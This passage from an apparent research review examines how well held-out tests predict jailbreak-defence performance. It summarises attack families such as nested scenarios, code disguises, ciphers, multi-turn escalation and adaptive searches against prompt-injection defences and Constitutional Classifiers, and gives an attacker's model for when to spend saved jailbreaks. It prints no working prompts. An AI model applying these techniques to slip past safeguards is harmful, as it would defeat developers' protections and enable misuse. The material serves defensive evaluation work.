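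In another experiment, Pu and colleagues drew two or three methods from a pool of five, trained on their operations, and tested on the other methods. Training on operations from ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and nests them in scenarios, and CodeAttack, which presents them as code, protected well against the other attacks. Operations from PAIR and FlipAttack gave much less protection. The researchers suggest that nested scenarios resemble another attack, which hides requests in the inputs to a software function, while FlipAttack's noise resembles little else. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new attacks. But the finding matters to evaluators, because two held-out sets of the same size can differ greatly in how well they represent other attacks.

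If new jailbreaks usually recombine known operations, evaluators could choose test attacks that cover those operations instead of counting attack names. They would still have to test combinations, because a model may detect a request that is translated or written in code but miss one that is both. The 21 operations form 210 pairs and 1,330 sets of three. The recombination view also becomes hard to refute if the operations are too broad. "General Scenario Construction", one of the 21, covers any fictional or hypothetical setting, so fitting a new jailbreak under that heading doesn't show that a defence will detect it.

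### Evidence that would support the premise for one defence

None of these studies supports premise 2 for jailbreaks in general, but an evaluator can look for evidence that it holds for a particular defence. The most direct method is to build several versions of the defence, each tuned without one attack family, and compare them with a model that had only ordinary refusal training. The premise gains support if the success rate of each withheld family falls by about as much as the success rates of the families used in tuning. The results for R2D2 on Mistral would count against it, since GCG's success rate fell by 35 points and PAIR's by 4. The team may change the defence after seeing these comparisons, so it should keep another family aside for the final test. The families should also differ in what they change inside the model, in keeping with the expansion function of Dai and colleagues.

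The evaluator should also examine the attacks that still succeed against the finished defence. If restoring the feature that the defence protects makes these attacks fail, they probably use the shared route, and strengthening the defence there should help against similar attacks. If they still succeed, the model has another weakness. Yu and colleagues found one with prompts that switched the model into Italian. An evaluator who finds a weakness like this has a reason to test other languages before treating the held-out score as evidence about new attacks.

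## Whether later jailbreaks resemble earlier ones

Attackers next year may favour a language, a disguise or a style of conversation that is rare in attacks today. Premise 3 is that such changes stay small. Anyone who tests with a fixed list of attacks relies on this premise, because the list can only include attacks that already exist. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, takes all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions.

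Evaluators can test the assumption on past attacks by splitting them by date. Suppose the purple team has collected 1,200 jailbreaks, 100 from each month of last year. In a random split, the team tunes its filter on 900 of them and tests it on the other 300. It may then tune the filter on jailbreaks from December and test it on ones from January. In a split by date, the team tunes the filter on the jailbreaks from January to September and tests it on those from October to December. Like a developer about to release a defence, the team then tunes the filter without seeing the later attacks. Holding out a whole source, as in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, or a whole dataset, as Fomin did, doesn't guarantee this order, because the held-out prompts may be older than the rest.

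### How malware detectors aged

Researchers who build malware detectors ran into this problem earlier. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known detectors with both kinds of split. For the random split, they trained on nine tenths of the apps and tested on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth they held out. For the split by date, they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of malicious apps that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

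With the random split, a detector called Drebin scored 0.85, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same information about each app, scored 0.84. With the split by date, Drebin scored 0.47 and DeepDrebin 0.36. The random split therefore made both detectors look good and nearly equal, when both were poor at catching later malware and DeepDrebin was clearly worse.

Kan and colleagues attribute the difference to how malware develops. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training data. If a family appears after a detector's release, the training data contains none of its members. Jailbreaks spread similarly, as people copy and edit templates that work.

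The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of time somewhat. The detectors were trained on nine tenths of five years' apps in the random split, but on only one year's apps in the split by date, so part of the fall may come from having less training data. Kan and colleagues also found that malicious Windows programs and PDF files changed less over time than Android malware, so the speed of change has to be measured separately for each kind of attack, including jailbreaks.

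Their rules for a fair test apply more directly to jailbreaks. One is that the harmful and harmless examples must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can appear to recognise malware when it has only learned to tell old apps from new ones. A jailbreak detector could likewise learn to tell old prompts from new ones if its jailbreaks came from 2023 and its harmless prompts from 2026.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

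In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector trained on earlier jailbreaks could catch later ones. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, and fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month's data to tell them apart. They did not update the detector after that, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

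Whether this supports premise 3 depends on what the evaluator wanted to predict. The detector still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at the end, so a prediction that it would keep catching nearly all of them would have been roughly right. But it was missing one in 18, so a predicted miss rate of about one in 500 would have been too low by a factor of about 27. The miss rate matters more to a developer who fears a few very harmful answers, because a user whose first template fails can try another.

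Piet and colleagues then tried updating the detector without human help. Each week, they used the current detector to label the new prompts, then retrained it on those labels. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.1% (one false alarm per thousand harmless queries), this cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on the true labels did no better. The method works only if last week's detector can correctly label nearly all of this week's jailbreaks, so its success is good evidence that these attacks changed little from one week to the next.

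Retraining was less reliable when the detector started with one week of labelled data instead of a month. At a 1% false-positive rate, the retrained detector then caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was not retrained. Detectors that were not retrained also differed from one another in how well they performed over time. Over ten training runs with different random seeds, their 4% miss rate had a margin of about two percentage points either way, compared with less than a tenth of a point for the retrained versions.

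### Resemblance built into the data

Some of the similarity between early and late jailbreaks comes from how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. They recovered 76 templates from archived copies of the site. For each day, they drew ten at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and added a different harmful request to each. Each template therefore appears about 40 times on average. A template that was popular in March could appear again in November, after the detector had already been trained on it.

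The overall miss rate mixes these familiar templates with new ones, but an evaluator interested in new jailbreaks would want the miss rate on the new ones alone. Suppose that 80% of the last month's jailbreaks (an invented share) used templates from the training month, and that the detector still missed only 0.2% of those. For the overall miss rate to be 5.5%, it would have to miss about 27% of the rest.

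The test may also have been harder than real life because the researchers dated each template from the day its vote count peaked and ignored its earlier votes. A developer watching real traffic would probably have seen some templates while they were still spreading, and could have trained on them sooner.

The dataset also covers a narrow range of attacks. Piet and colleagues included only human-written jailbreaks that fit into a single message and worked with many different requests. They assumed attackers did not know about the detector. They left out automated attacks such as GCG because these were less common and required more money and expertise.

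In tests with automated attacks, the regularly retrained detector caught 12% of GCG prompts and 9% of AutoDAN prompts. GCG, a very different kind of attack, appeared in 2023, during the months when the dataset shows slow change. If attackers had used the method widely, the detector would have missed most GCG prompts.

Piet and colleagues had a second system for such cases, which recognises a jailbreak by its effect. If a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the jailbreak from the request, tries it on ten other harmful requests, and raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN ones. On the main dataset, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a 1% false-positive rate. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1% as the share it caught.) A defence like this depends less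 on premise 3, because a new jailbreak can have the same effect as earlier ones even if it looks nothing like them.

### Learning from the first examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the view that no fixed defence would stop every new jailbreak. They proposed that developers watch for successful attacks and adapt within a short time, and they measured how much protection a few examples could give. Their benchmark used six strategies:

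- PAIR
- ReNeLLM
- Skeleton Key, which asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing
- many-shot prompting
- Crescendo, which leads a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic
- ciphers

Each strategy also had a variant meant to imitate an attacker who modifies an old method. For instance, the cipher variant used Morse code, and the many-shot variant used longer prompts.

The best defence was built from one successful example of each strategy. A language model wrote about a thousand imitations per strategy, and the researchers fine-tuned an input classifier on them. Across three protected models, this lowered the success rate by an average of 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the altered variants. The original strategies therefore kept 0.4% of their earlier success rate, and the altered variants kept 6.4%, about 16 times as much.

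In another method, a language model wrote text-matching rules from the examples. These rules also did very well against the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effectiveness against the variants. A test on fresh prompts from the original strategies would have missed most of this difference between the two defences.

Even the variants are a mild test of premise 3, because Peng and colleagues created them by modifying strategies that the defence had already seen. The experiment therefore shows how well one example of a strategy protects against variants of it, but not how well the defence would handle a seventh strategy. The approach also assumes that somebody notices successful jailbreaks soon after they happen.

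Later researchers have built systems around the same idea. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B, an existing safety classifier, stopped only 50%, 20% and 12% of prompts from three attacks that the test treated as unseen, and argues for defences that keep updating. One of the three attacks encoded the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Such encodings were not new in 2025, so these failures are better evidence of gaps in one classifier than of change in attacks over time.

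### An unchanged defence in production

The most direct test of premise 3 would freeze several defences and run them against jailbreaks published afterwards. Such studies are hard to find. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close, but it covers a single product, a guardrail (a separate model that screens prompts and answers) from the Chinese company Sangfor. Sangfor deployed the original version on 30 March 2026. From April to June, the company watched for threats that got past the guardrail and updated it after each one.

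The study follows six of these threats. Three involve new subjects, such as helping people gamble, and the other three are jailbreak techniques. Ming and colleagues ran each version of the guardrail on test sets drawn mostly from real customer traffic. These are the F1 scores for the jailbreaks, out of 100, with the results for Qwen3Guard-8B, an open guardrail that the researchers did not update:

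| Technique | Sangfor's original version | Last version before the technique's own update | After its own update | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 86.3 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 77.6 |

The mathematical jailbreaks came last, after five updates for other threats, including both of the other jailbreak techniques. Training on those earlier threats raised the score by about 11 points in total, much less than the further 28 points gained by training on mathematical notation.

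Between the original and final versions of Sangfor's guardrail, its score on mathematical jailbreaks rose by 39 points, but its score on each of six public general safety benchmarks changed by about 3 points or less. An evaluator relying on those benchmarks would have judged the two versions nearly equal.

The original version caught 97% of the role-play jailbreaks, but it also wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless role-play.

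An evaluator can't use these figures to estimate how often later attacks succeed. Ming and colleagues chose threats that had already got past the guardrail, so the original version's low scores are unsurprising. Some of the researchers also work for Sangfor, which sells the product. The techniques were new to this guardrail but not necessarily new elsewhere, since role-play was among the most common jailbreaks of 2023. Qwen3Guard scored 93.4 on classical Chinese, which suggests that Sangfor's guardrail struggled there partly because of gaps in its training.

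The company counted fifteen new threats that needed an update within about two months, or roughly one every four days. If other products face new threats at a similar rate, a held-out result could be out of date within weeks.

A developer that keeps its old models could run a better test with little effort. It would take a year-old version, with the defences it had then, and try every jailbreak published since, including those that fail. It should also run the same attacks on a model without the defences, because newer attacks may succeed more often just because they are stronger. Comparing the results would help to show how much of any decline in the defence's effectiveness came from attacks it was never built to handle.

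### From single messages to conversations

Attackers can also change how they use a chatbot. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four finished defences through a chat window. Up to three people worked on each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, with 30 minutes each, and they could send as many messages as they liked. Human reviewers and an automatic grader checked the apparent successes. The researchers compared the results with six automated attacks that each use a single message. The combined column counts a request as broken if any of the six succeeded:

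| Defence | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The abstract reports success rates above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates, but this is true only of latent adversarial training and Cygnet. The testers succeeded about half the time against representation rerouting, and DeRTa had already done badly against automated attacks. The 0% success rates for automated attacks on Cygnet come from its developers' own paper, so they are not directly comparable with the other figures. Even so, Cygnet looked safer than representation rerouting against automated attacks but did worse against people, so the automated results would have misled a buyer choosing between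 them.

Li and colleagues rightly urge caution in comparing the human and automated rates, because the study can't separate the effect of using several messages from the effect of using people instead of programs. The human testers could also change course after a refusal, which falls under premise 4, but PAIR, one of the six automated attacks, also revises its prompt in response to the target model. Still, the human attacks came after the defences were finished, and the near-zero success rate of the older automated methods did not indicate how often people would succeed.

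*Breaking the Assumptions* found a similar gap and advises practitioners to try at least one family of multi-turn attacks before they trust a defence. Neither of the dated records covers such attacks, so neither shows how quickly they change from year to year. Piet and colleagues excluded them, and Sangfor's updating system handles only single requests and single exchanges, because nearly all of its customers' traffic takes that form.

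## Whether attackers will tailor their attacks to the defence

Li and colleagues hired testers who could read each refusal and change their approach, which a stored prompt can't do. Premise 4 assumes that future attackers won't gain much by studying the defence or by adjusting their prompts until it fails. This is a separate issue from jailbreaks drifting from year to year, which can happen even if no attacker has heard of the defence.

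A held-out attack is not necessarily adaptive. It is new to the developer, who did not know about it while building the defence, but its writer may never have heard of the defence. An attack is adaptive only if the attacker used knowledge of the defence to build it.

### Old prompts, fresh runs and tailored attacks

An evaluator could test the purple team's finished filter by replaying prompts written earlier to attack other models. The evaluator could also run a general method, such as a suffix search, on the defended model to produce new prompts suited to it. A third option is to read how the filter works and design an attack to get past it. For example, if the filter blocks any answer containing "purple", the attack might ask the model to spell the word backwards.

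All of these attacks can be held out, as long as the purple team doesn't use them in tuning. Only the tailored attack is fully adaptive. A fresh run adjusts its prompts to the model's responses but follows the same method regardless of the defence, and a replay doesn't adjust its prompts at all.

It is now common to run attacks afresh against a defence rather than replay old ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a large fresh run, in which an attacking model used four families of automated attack on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests. The results of a fresh run can differ considerably from those of a replay, as they did when *AttentionSwitch* reran PAIR on its defended models.

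Nasr and colleagues report all three kinds of test for one defence, MELON, which protects AI agents from prompt injections. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, a stock prompt succeeded 23% of the time. An automated search with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of its design 95%. Much of the rise from 23% to 76% reflects the general strength of the search. Against the same model without a defence, the search succeeded every time and the stock prompt 35% of the time. MELON therefore lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points for the stock prompt but only 5 for the tailored attack.

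### Twelve defences, two of them tested against jailbreaks

MELON was one of 12 published defences tested in that study, which appeared in October 2025. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defence, adjusted it to the defence's design and did not tightly limit computing power. They reached success rates of about 90% or more against ten of the 12. The exceptions were PIGuard, a filter against which they reached 71%, and Data Sentinel, against which they scored over 80% on a slightly different measure.

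Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, but only two of them against jailbreaks. RPO, which extends the model's instructions with a passage optimised against known attacks, failed 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which uses representation rerouting, failed on every HarmBench request. Even the human testers in the earlier study by Li and colleagues broke this kind of defence on only about half the requests, though the two studies graded answers differently.

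The other ten defences faced prompt injections. The developers of one, MetaSecAlign, trained Llama-3.3-70B to ignore injected instructions and reported an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. The adaptive search reached 96%. It reached 100% against the ordinary Llama model, so the training lowered the success rate by 4 points. The training also raised the median number of attempts before the first success from 14 to 37.

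These ten results may exaggerate how easily an attacker could get past a good jailbreak filter. An attacker can use a prompt injection to make an agent do something ordinary, such as sending an email, and Nasr and colleagues note that a filter can't flag such requests without also flagging many legitimate ones. But a jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, which an output filter can look for. Stand-alone filters are often meant to catch jailbreaks too, but Nasr and colleagues tested the four in their study only on injections, so the results are weak evidence of how well such filters stop jailbreaks.

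Nasr and colleagues looked through the successful prompts that the automated search had written for AgentDojo and noticed no completely new strategy. The attacks succeeded by fitting familiar techniques to a particular target. So even if future attacks exploit the same weaknesses as the test attacks, as premise 2 says, the test could still give far too low an estimate because premise 4 is false.

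Nasr and colleagues argue that security testing can't rely on "good faith" generalisation. A program that reads handwritten postcodes is useful even if it has learned only common styles of handwriting, because people don't choose their handwriting to confuse it. But an attacker looks for whatever a defence handles worst, so results on prompts that weren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses can be a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker. Nasr and colleagues add that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

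### Whether a fixed test can still rank defences

A test that gives the wrong success rate might still put defences in the right order. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to examine this, but their AgentDojo results allow a rough check. The fixed attack here is a single stock prompt, and the figures are attack success rates:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
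|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini, ranking the eight systems by the stock prompt gave much the same order as ranking them by the search, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. A buyer who relied on the stock prompt would have chosen reasonably well but been badly wrong about how safe the chosen system was. On Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was only about 0.39. On GPT-5 Mini, the stock prompt never worked, so it could not be used to rank the systems, although the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time.

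A large collection of stored prompts would probably rank defences better than a single prompt. The search results are also noisy, since each comes from one run and Nasr and colleagues report that runs vary a good deal. They conclude that defences which only change the prompt add no robustness. Spotlighting is one of these defences, yet it lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop that could be real or due to chance.

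### Attackers who copy

Some people who try to jailbreak a model lack the skill or patience to design an attack. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters can usefully block unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Many people copy prompts from websites such as JailbreakChat, and a replay test does almost exactly what they do. Anthropic treats this as a separate threat in a February 2026 risk report, which has a section on highly effective universal jailbreaks that are publicly known. But it is hard to find data on how many real attackers reuse known prompts, so it is hard to say what share of the threat a replay test covers.

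Attackers who copy jailbreaks also depend on the people who write new ones. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model faces 1,000 attackers, 990 of whom only copy, and that the prompts in circulation fail against it. A replay test would correctly predict that those 990 will fail. But if one of the other ten finds a jailbreak that works and posts it online, all 990 can use it until the developer responds. A good replay result is therefore valid only until a more capable attacker publishes a working jailbreak, and its value depends on how quickly the developer notices.

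This may be acceptable to a developer worried about large numbers of minor abuses. It is less acceptable if the developer fears that one determined group will get help with a weapon, because such a group has good reason to tailor its attack and no reason to publish it.

### Why adaptive results are hard to compare

Adaptive attacks reveal much more, but the main objections to using them every time are that they are expensive and that their results depend on who carries them out. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to inject instructions into AI agents for $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that the automated search had also attempted, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% of the time for the search.

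The comparison doesn't show that a typical person beats the search, because it counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, whereas the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, but the other two did worse than the search, so testing with either of them alone would have made the system look safer than the search did.

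All 29 scenarios involved prompt injection, so they provide no direct comparison of people and programs on jailbreaks. The organisers also didn't tell participants which defences they might face, so participants could learn from the agent's behaviour but could not design an attack around a published defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers which defences they might face.

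Comparisons between defences can also be misleading. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of the participants' submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but the rate may also have been higher because different people made the submissions or the same people had more practice. Replaying the same prompts against every defence avoids this problem.

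An attacker that adapts to a defence may also adapt to the grader. One of the automated attacks raised its score by repeating a string many times, so the higher score was not evidence that the defence was weak. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand, which adds to the work of testing.

### A standard attack for jailbreak tests

Researchers who study image classifiers dealt with similar problems by agreeing on a strong automated attack, AutoAttack, that anyone could run from scratch on a new defence. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) argues that jailbreak research needs an equivalent. It criticises existing adaptive attacks for needing either too much human effort or, like those of Nasr and colleagues, unrealistic amounts of computing power.

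The proposed attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains one language model to write jailbreaks for another, using a third model's judgement of how harmful the answers are. It needs only the target's answers, so it can test a closed model together with any filters around it. The researchers trained it on 60 harmful requests and kept 40 others for testing. All but one of the compared attacks had the same budget of 512 answers per request, so differences in effort should distort the results less than they do in a competition.

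On models without added defences, IHO did at least as well as the best existing attack. It also did considerably better than earlier attacks against GLM-5.3-Flash, which users reach through a service with an undisclosed detector, although nobody had adjusted IHO for that detector. The researchers call IHO "adapting" to distinguish it from fully adaptive attacks, which people design for one defence, and in the terms used above it is a strong fresh run.

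Such results depend heavily on the grader. In their human study, automated graders overestimated attack success by up to 213%, which would turn a true rate of 20% into a reported 63%. IHO is especially exposed to this error because it uses a grader's scores in training. But it still did considerably better than the strongest rival when people judged the answers.

A standard attack would make adaptive tests cheaper and easier to compare, but it would be harder to keep held out. Developers could run IHO while tuning their defences, and the evaluator's later run would produce new prompts with a method the developers had already used. For example, training Mistral with R2D2, which uses GCG attacks, lowered GCG's success rate far more than PAIR's. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against treating automated attacks as targets for their defences. An evaluator who uses a standard attack would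 still need another method that the developer has not used for tuning.

### Paying people to attack one defence

The fullest public record of human attacks on a jailbreak defence is about Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

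Sharma, Tong and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic explained the system's architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one approach that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours attacking the system (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

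This is much stronger evidence than a replay could provide, because the attackers knew about the defence and could earn money by beating it. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a general-purpose product. The testers' best reports also mostly exploited the automatic grader, for example with very long answers that collected points through volume. Sharma and colleagues see this as attackers targeting the weakest part of the system, here the scoring.

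The researchers also built a more practical version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model. They tested it on stored prompts, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%, and no single technique got answers to all ten questions. However, the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to block as many prompts as possible in their jailbreak dataset. If they included the held-out prompts in that step, the defence was partly tuned on them.

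In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its constitutional classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to its post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it over a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included role-play and ciphers, both already known from attacks on other models.

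Participants had help that real attackers would lack. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could have updated them after spotting an attack. Even so, results on the stored prompts had given no sign that people could find a universal jailbreak with a few days' work.

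Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report further bounty programmes for the original design and its successors. They count a high-risk weakness whenever one attack answers more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak has to answer all eight at that level:

| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks |
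|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The original design created a weakness because each classifier saw only part of the exchange, and attackers found ways to make each part look harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. An attack written before a defence existed can exploit a flaw the defence creates only by luck. This is a reason to expect even varied, strong held-out prompts to miss weaknesses.

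The zero for the two-stage version shows how much the result depends on who does the testing. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Other people had made more than half a million attempts without finding one.

The production version's zero comes from a similar programme, with an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Its rate of high-risk weaknesses per attempt was the lowest of the four, but testers found only one such weakness. If attempts were independent and the production version were no better than the two-stage one, testers would have found at most one about 48% of the time. Anthropic's own researchers ran and reported all these tests, though they did report the experts' success, which is some evidence of their candour.

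The same researchers also made sensible use of stored attacks, to compare many possible designs. They tested the designs on about 7,000 exchanges collected from testers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. Hiring people to attack every design would have cost far more. They also used this set to choose how to combine two classifiers, so its scores make the combined system look slightly better than it is. They then had people attack the finished system.

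### What developers report about current models

Developers now tend to mix these methods. To test GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked, ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers, and had people inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks. OpenAI describes this testing in a safety overview and in the system card, its report on the model's safety tests.

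The check on earlier jailbreaks replays old attacks, but these were probably not held out, because OpenAI says its programme includes fixing the jailbreaks it finds. A pass therefore mostly shows that earlier fixes still work. The new automated attacks are fresh runs, and the human testing may include tailored attacks if OpenAI gave the testers details of the safeguards.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers might have caught some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse. The comparison would favour Astra if testers found some of the jailbreaks by attacking Sol, since they would have tailored those prompts to Sol's weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues give a similar warning about replaying their testers' prompts on improved classifiers that the testers had never targeted.

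Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes attempts by people inside and outside the company to get past the model's cyber safeguards. The company's risk report lists a continuing bounty programme and a rapid-response process among its protections. Readers need to know how long the testers worked, what they knew about the safeguards, and how close the best attempt came to judge claims like these. The papers on Constitutional Classifiers give all of this, so their results are easier to interpret than a single refusal rate.

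### Jailbreaks that attackers may be saving

Even a good test can use only the attacks that somebody has revealed or can find in the time available. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, suggests that some attackers may be saving their best methods. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, and the same jailbreak may be worth more later against a more capable model.

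Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so that the chance it still works halves every h months. Suppose also that a model's abilities double every τ months, and that each doubling adds as much value to the jailbreak as it has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time, h ÷ ln 2 − τ, where h is the jailbreak's half-life and τ is the doubling time. If that is negative, the attacker should not wait. The essay takes a doubling time of about 4.3 months from measurements of the length of task that models can complete. If the half-life is three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak almost immediately, but if it is a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months and can expect nearly twice the value of using it at once.

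The formula's result depends on the half-life, which nobody has measured. The essay mentions an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years. Putting that figure into the formula gives a wait of almost seven years, which is hard to believe when developers replace their models every few months. The formula also treats using a jailbreak as a single event, though an attacker could use one sparingly now and still have it later.

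The essay also suggests that some people with the skills to build strong attacks may not have bothered yet, because current models can't do what they want. They would start only when models became more useful to them, so strong new attacks could appear later even if nobody is hoarding jailbreaks now.

Both suggestions are conjectures, and the essay offers no data on withheld attacks. If either is right, the attacks available to evaluators underrepresent the most capable attackers, and collecting more public prompts would not fix this. Withholding would also be hard to confirm afterwards, because if a jailbreak that appears next year also works on this year's models, an attacker may have been saving it, or nobody may have thought of it before.

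## How much a few attacks can say about risk

If some attackers are saving their best jailbreaks, evaluators have to test with the rest, which may amount to only five or six families. Premise 5 requires the test attacks to be numerous and strong enough to support the reported number. Even a test with hundreds of prompts may not meet this requirement, because the prompts can come from very few kinds of attack.

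### Five hundred prompts or five families

Suppose an evaluator tries 500 held-out prompts on the purple model and none of them gets it to write the word. If the model failed on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in 500 independent attempts would be (1 − p)^500. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006.

The evaluator can be fairly confident that the model fails on no more than about 0.6% of prompts of the same kind.

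Now suppose that the 500 prompts consist of 100 from each of five families. Prompts from one family tend to fail together, and the hundredth suffix adds almost nothing to what the evaluator knows about role-play. On the question of how the model will handle families that nobody has invented yet, the evaluator has five observations, not 500. If a share q of all families would break the defence, and the evaluator had sampled five of them independently, the chance that none of the five broke it would be (1 − q)^5. The upper bound on q is then

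1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

A defence could therefore get a perfect score even if 45% of attack families would break it. If 5,000 prompts from the same five families all failed, the bound for prompts would fall to 0.06%, but the bound for families would stay at 45%. Lowering that bound to 10% would require testing 29 families and having none succeed.

The 45% is an upper limit rather than a best guess. An evaluator who initially treated every value of q as equally likely would now estimate a one-in-seven chance that the next family breaks the defence. Evaluators also need to define "break", because a family that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 3%.

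In practice, prompts from one family don't all succeed or fail together, so the evidence is worth between five and 500 independent observations. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, because people in the same household tend to give similar answers. With 100 prompts per family and a correlation of ρ between prompts from the same family, 500 prompts are worth about 500 ÷ (1 + 99ρ) independent ones for estimating the average success rate across families. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces that number to about 46.

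Many published tests don't report even the uncertainty about prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that test sets usually contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to be much larger, partly because real-world prompts won't come from the same distribution as the benchmark. They also concede that a small set can be enough when the effect is large. Fifty requests are plenty to show that an attack nearly always works, though it takes far more to show that one nearly always fails.

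### The chance that the strongest attack is still to come

An evaluator who worries about the worst attack will want to know how likely it is that some future family will beat everything in the test. Suppose the test contains n held-out families and attackers go on to invent k more. Assume that the families are exchangeable, which means that the order in which they appear carries no information about how strong they are, and that no two are equally strong. Then the strongest of the n + k families is equally likely to be any of them. Since k of them lie in the future, the chance that the strongest is a future one is

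k ÷ (n + k).

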